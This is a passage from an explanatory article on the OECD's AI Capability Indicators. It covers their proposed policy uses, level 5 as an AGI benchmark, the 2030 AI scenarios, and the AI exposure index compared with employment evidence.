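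The ratings could in turn help identify hazards, because an event counts as a hazard only if it could plausibly lead to harm, and that judgement depends partly on what AI can do. At present they are too coarse and too old to help much. They have five levels and cover only one date, November 2024, so nobody can compare a change in capability with a change in incidents.

The OECD does not appear to have linked the indicators to its incident tracking. Its Policy Navigator lists the indicators alongside the incident definitions and the reporting framework, as separate entries. The planned additions to the incident monitor are open submissions, court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities. GPAI approved the reporting form half a year before the indicators came out, which helps explain why the form has no field for a capability level. A useful first step would be to require submitters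 to give the product's name and version if they know them. Researchers could then test the same system, or at least find out how it compared with the best AI of its time.

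## How governments are meant to use the indicators and how they have been used

The OECD wants governments to use the indicators to check AI developers' claims, help monitor AI under EU law, and find the occupations most exposed to AI. It also wants education ministries to reconsider what schools teach. It suggests that reaching level 5 on every scale could mark the arrival of general intelligence. By December 2026 the OECD had used the indicators in two substantial papers of its own, one on how AI might develop by 2030 and one on occupations, but there is much less evidence that governments have used them.

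### Checking developers' claims

The OECD argues that the indicators let policy makers verify for themselves what technology leaders say about AI progress. It says officials hear that AI will save the world or destroy it, while the evidence comes as benchmark scores that even AI researchers struggle to relate to real work. Officials can also try a released model themselves, and some countries, including the UK, have institutes that test models directly. The OECD responds, correctly, that no existing set of tests covers the full range of abilities people use at work. But a ministry that wants to know about one model will still learn more from testing it than from the indicators.

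The argument also depends on the OECD being independent, since the OECD has no AI to sell. But its experts rely heavily on published results, many of which come from the companies whose claims the experts are supposed to check. The OECD's planned testing programme would reduce this dependence, but it does not exist yet.

An official has to translate a company's claim into a level on a scale. This works for sweeping claims. If a company says that AI can replace teachers, the official can ask for evidence of level 5 social interaction. But most claims concern a particular product, and the OECD concedes that the indicators are too broad to evaluate specific applications.

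Finally, the ratings have to be as recent as the claim they are used to check. A developer launching a model in December 2026 could fairly object that they describe an earlier generation of AI. Until the OECD publishes its planned updates, officials can use the scales to ask better questions, but not to verify claims about new models.

### Regulation and schools

The OECD also recommends the indicators for implementing the EU's AI Act, because the Act requires regular monitoring of AI. The scales could give regulators a common description of what AI can currently do. They would be less useful for applying the Act to a company, because the company's duties apply to particular systems and models, while the ratings cover the best AI of any kind. The OECD adds that the levels can show when AI begins to raise ethical or safety concerns, for example by acting autonomously in war or health care.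 It has not said which level on which scale should cause concern, and regulators would need to know that.

The OECD describes two ways AI could change schools. If AI could reliably give lessons and feedback, teachers might spend more time mentoring and motivating pupils. If AI could do many of the tasks that pupils will face as adults, schools might have to drop some learning goals, revise others and add new ones. A ministry would compare the level a task requires with the level AI has reached, then ask whether society wants AI to do the task.

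The last step matters most, because a machine's ability to do something is a weak reason to stop teaching it. Children still learn arithmetic decades after calculators became cheap, partly because later mathematics depends on it. The OECD accepts that some abilities may remain essential for practical, cognitive or intrinsic reasons, and says that such questions of value cannot be answered with the indicators. It planned to explore them through vignettes, short descriptions of how a job or a classroom might change. The first one it published describes a pandemic in which AI with level 3 problem solving finds a treatment while people run the experiments on mice and manage the crisis. For education, the project's OECD page lists a November 2025 working paper with a case study on writing.

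### Level 5 as a mark of general intelligence

The OECD defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the full range of human cognitive and social abilities, and proposes level 5 on all nine scales as a possible benchmark for it. Not all developers share this definition. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of most economically valuable work, and a system could do most paid work without the world-class creativity that level 5 requires. The OECD argues that existing definitions are too abstract to measure, citing Google DeepMind's description of superhuman AGI as a system that outperforms every human at every task.

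The benchmark works only if the nine scales cover the abilities in the definition. The OECD plans to add more capabilities, so it does not treat its list as complete. The list also includes manipulation and robotic intelligence, which are not in the definition, so a system that equalled people in every cognitive and social ability but had no body would fail the benchmark.

Level 5 also has to mean human-level performance, but on the creativity scale only exceptional people reach it, so hardly anyone would score 5 on every scale. The OECD has not yet decided which people each scale should compare AI with.

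A harder problem is that nine specialised programs could each earn a 5 on a different scale without any of them being general. The robotic intelligence scale partly guards against this, because it measures how well a machine co-ordinates the full range of human abilities. The simplest remedy would be to require a single system to reach level 5 on every scale.

The OECD concludes that governments can use the benchmark's evidence of where AI falls short of level 5, instead of conjecture, to assess "AGI-level" risks. This is reasonable for risks that depend on generality, such as AI replacing most workers. But a system needs only a few strong abilities to carry out a damaging cyberattack, and it could have them while scoring 2 on physical manipulation. Lower scores are therefore poor evidence that AI is safe, although a single system reaching level 5 on all nine scales would be strong evidence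 of general intelligence.

### Four scenarios for 2030

In February 2026, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) used the indicators' nine scales to describe what AI might be able to do by the end of the decade. Hobbs, Docherty and their colleagues work outside the education directorate, in the OECD's foresight unit and its AI division. Stuart Elliott and two AIFS colleagues advised them on the indicators, GPAI delegates commented, and the writers of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of AI risks, also contributed.

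The four scenarios differ in how fast the best AI improves after 2025:

- **Progress Stalls.** AI in 2030 closely resembles AI in 2025, much as passenger aircraft stopped getting faster after 1960. It still makes things up and needs detailed prompting and review.
- **Progress Slows.** AI is a useful assistant for well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days, but is weak at learning new skills after release.
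- **Progress Continues.** AI can do many professional tasks that would take a person about a month, provided they are entirely digital. People set the goals and limits.
- **Progress Accelerates.** AI matches or surpasses people in most or all cognitive abilities and can revise its own strategic goals. Most robots still lag behind people.

Hobbs and colleagues gave each scenario hypothetical scores for 2030. The scores for Progress Stalls are the same as the ratings for November 2024.

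| Scale | 2024 rating and Progress Stalls | Progress Slows | Progress Continues | Progress Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
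| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The paper gives no probabilities. The nine experts interviewed for it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, mostly expected something like Progress Slows or Progress Continues, but all thought a wide range of outcomes plausible.

Each scenario also has variants in which some abilities advance faster than others. In one variant of Progress Accelerates, AI scores 5 on all nine scales, which Hobbs and colleagues call one version of AGI. In another, called superintelligence, it scores "more than 5" on seven of them, which is undefined because the scales end at 5.

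Hobbs and colleagues considered evidence up to October 2025, including AI's gold-medal performance at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, but measured change "from 2025" using the ratings from November 2024. This baseline is a weakness because the scores for Progress Stalls do not show any progress made between November 2024 and October 2025.

The paper's predictions about how long a task AI can complete are easier to check. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and AI counts as able to complete a task if it succeeds at least half the time. The data come from METR, a research group that tests AI models. METR found that the length of software engineering tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months. The Progress Continues scenario extends that trend to mid-2030. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, and in Progress Accelerates,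 each is 10% faster. Progress Stalls allows only one more doubling.

For software tasks, this gives four hours if progress stalls, two days if it slows, 24 days if it continues and more than a month if it accelerates. These are 24-hour days, so 24 days means about 576 hours of work, or more than three months in a full-time job. The starting point is also uncertain, because the paper puts OpenAI's GPT-5 at 217 minutes in the text and 137 in a table. The four-hour figure fits the lower number, since doubling the higher one gives a little over seven hours.

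AI has already passed both. By December 2026 the best AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This is little evidence of which of the faster scenarios is closest. Under the paper's assumptions, task length would grow from 137 minutes in August 2025 to roughly nine hours by December 2026 if progress slows and eleven if it continues, and task measurements are too imprecise to distinguish the two.

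Progress Stalls also describes AI as capable of only some university-level mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude, which the Lean community certified in November 2026, is far beyond that level. One variant of the scenario, "AI as a Narrow Tool", is harder to rule out. In it, systems become much better at coding and proving theorems but remain poor at other kinds of problem. To tell whether this is happening, governments would need new ratings for the abilities that mathematics does not test.

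### The exposure measure

The AI exposure measure, which the OECD published on 26 May 2026, is the most direct attempt to make the ratings useful to labour ministries. Its AI Capability Gap index measures the difference between what AI can do and what occupations require, so a small gap means high exposure. The OECD says the measure should help governments judge how AI may affect work and education over the next five to ten years.

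The OECD had outlined the approach in 2025. For an initial representative sample of occupations, people who know each one well would judge which level it requires on each of the nine scales. Statistical methods and AI would extend their judgements to the other occupations in O*NET, an American database of about 900 occupations. Analysts would then calculate the gap between the required levels and AI's current ones. The OECD called an early version of the result the "AI Catch-Up Index" in its technical report.

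In 2025 the OECD illustrated the comparison with a teaching task, adapting lessons to pupils with different needs. It tentatively judged that the task requires level 5 in language and social interaction and level 4 in problem solving, because a teacher has to notice what is holding a pupil back and respond with tact. AI's ratings in November 2024 were level 3 in language and level 2 in the other two, so it fell two or three levels short in each ability.

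These shortfalls add up to seven, but this sum is only an illustration, and the index may weight the scales differently. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?*, an article for financial advisers, reports a gap of 5.8 for teaching occupations as a group. The lower figure is not surprising, since adapting lessons is one of a teacher's harder tasks and the group covers many jobs.

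Office and administrative support had the smallest gap of any group, at 0.8. Production occupations followed at 2.0, food preparation and serving at 2.5, and sales at 2.6. Legal occupations and teaching both had a gap of 5.8, and community and social service had the largest, at 6.4. Some individual jobs, including billing clerks and data entry keyers, scored at or near zero.

A single total doesn't show which abilities AI lacks. AI was at level 2 or 3 on every scale in 2024, so it could fall short by at most three levels on any one, and a gap of 6.4 must combine shortfalls on several. Two occupations with the same total may therefore need quite different policies. Wealth Professional points out that a data entry keyer and a warehouse worker may both be highly exposed, the keyer to language systems and the warehouse worker to robots, and would need different retraining.

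The index is meant to reflect current AI, but the only ratings the OECD had published by May 2026 were from November 2024, so it probably describes AI as it was then. If AI's cognitive abilities rose by just one level, high exposure would spread to computing, mathematics, business and finance, and to parts of management and the life sciences. A new panel would probably raise AI's problem-solving rating to level 3 for mathematics and science, so the exposure scores of some of those occupations may already be too low.

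### Exposure and what has happened to jobs

High exposure has not yet led to mass job losses. In December 2026 the OECD's *The employment impact of AI* reported on surveys of employers and workers in 14 countries. Few firms said AI had played a major role in staff cuts, and most expected no AI-related cuts in the near future. The risk appeared larger for people early in their careers, low-skilled workers and those at large employers. Many workers were nevertheless worried about their jobs.

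The surveys covered more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers, according to the OECD. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026) that 39% of employers using AI had increased their staff over the previous year and 11% had reduced it. Growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI, so these figures do not show that AI creates jobs.

The exposure index and the surveys can both be right. The index measures what AI could do, and the OECD says it does not forecast job losses, a point Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* also stresses. Employers still have to decide that AI is worth the cost, reorganise the work and comply with regulation. Even where employers offer AI tools, many workers do not use them. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American workers and found that exposure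 scores explained some, but far from all, of the differences in generative AI use between occupations. In most occupations, fewer than half of workers used it.

Demand can also grow when AI makes a service cheaper. Jeffrey Roach, an economist quoted by Wealth Professional, cites diagnostic imaging centres, which were hiring in spring 2026 although many people had expected AI to reduce their staff. Demand for bookkeepers, who are also exposed to AI, had fallen.

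Surveys may also miss AI's effect on hiring, because a manager who leaves a post unfilled may not describe this as a cut caused by AI. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, followed Danish firms that first used AI in 2023. By late 2025, employment at these firms was 11% lower, relative to its earlier trend, than at firms without AI. The firms hired less but did not lay people off. Hiring was 25% below trend in occupations exposed to AI and 7% below in others. The effect was too small to show in Denmark's total employment.

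The Danish and OECD results differ on who is most at risk. Bonin and colleagues found the whole effect in firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, whereas the OECD brief points to large employers. The Danish study tracked payrolls and the OECD brief used survey responses, so they measured different things, but a government would still need to resolve the conflict before deciding where to direct support.

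Exposure also doesn't measure how well people would cope with losing a job. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) used a different exposure measure and found 37.1 million Americans in the most exposed quarter of the workforce. Of these, 26.5 million worked in occupations whose members were better placed than average to find other work. Another 6.1 million were highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt, and they were concentrated in clerical and administrative jobs. The OECD index has its smallest gap for the same kind of work, so its warning deserves most attention for this group, even without mass layoffs.

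### Evidence of use by governments

No government is clearly known to have based a law, a budget or a school curriculum on the ratings. The closest governments have come is commenting on the scenarios paper, in which Hobbs and colleagues thank the delegations of nine countries, including Brazil, India, Spain and the UK. These comments show that officials have read and discussed work built on the indicators, but not that they have used it in their own countries' policies. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform has summarised the technical report, but this too is evidence only of awareness.

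Older OECD figures still circulate. A committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE, 2026) discussed how AI might affect employment in a draft resolution of September 2026. It cited the OECD's estimate, which predates the indicators, that occupations at the highest risk of automation account for 27% of jobs in member countries. A percentage of jobs is easier for politicians to quote than a rating of 2 for problem solving, which needs explaining.

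Unlike PISA, the ratings don't give each country a result, so ministers have no poor national score to explain. The exposure measure could produce national results, because countries differ in how many clerks, teachers and factory workers they employ. Digital Watch lists country-level assessments as one possible extension, which would give labour ministries a figure for their own workforce.
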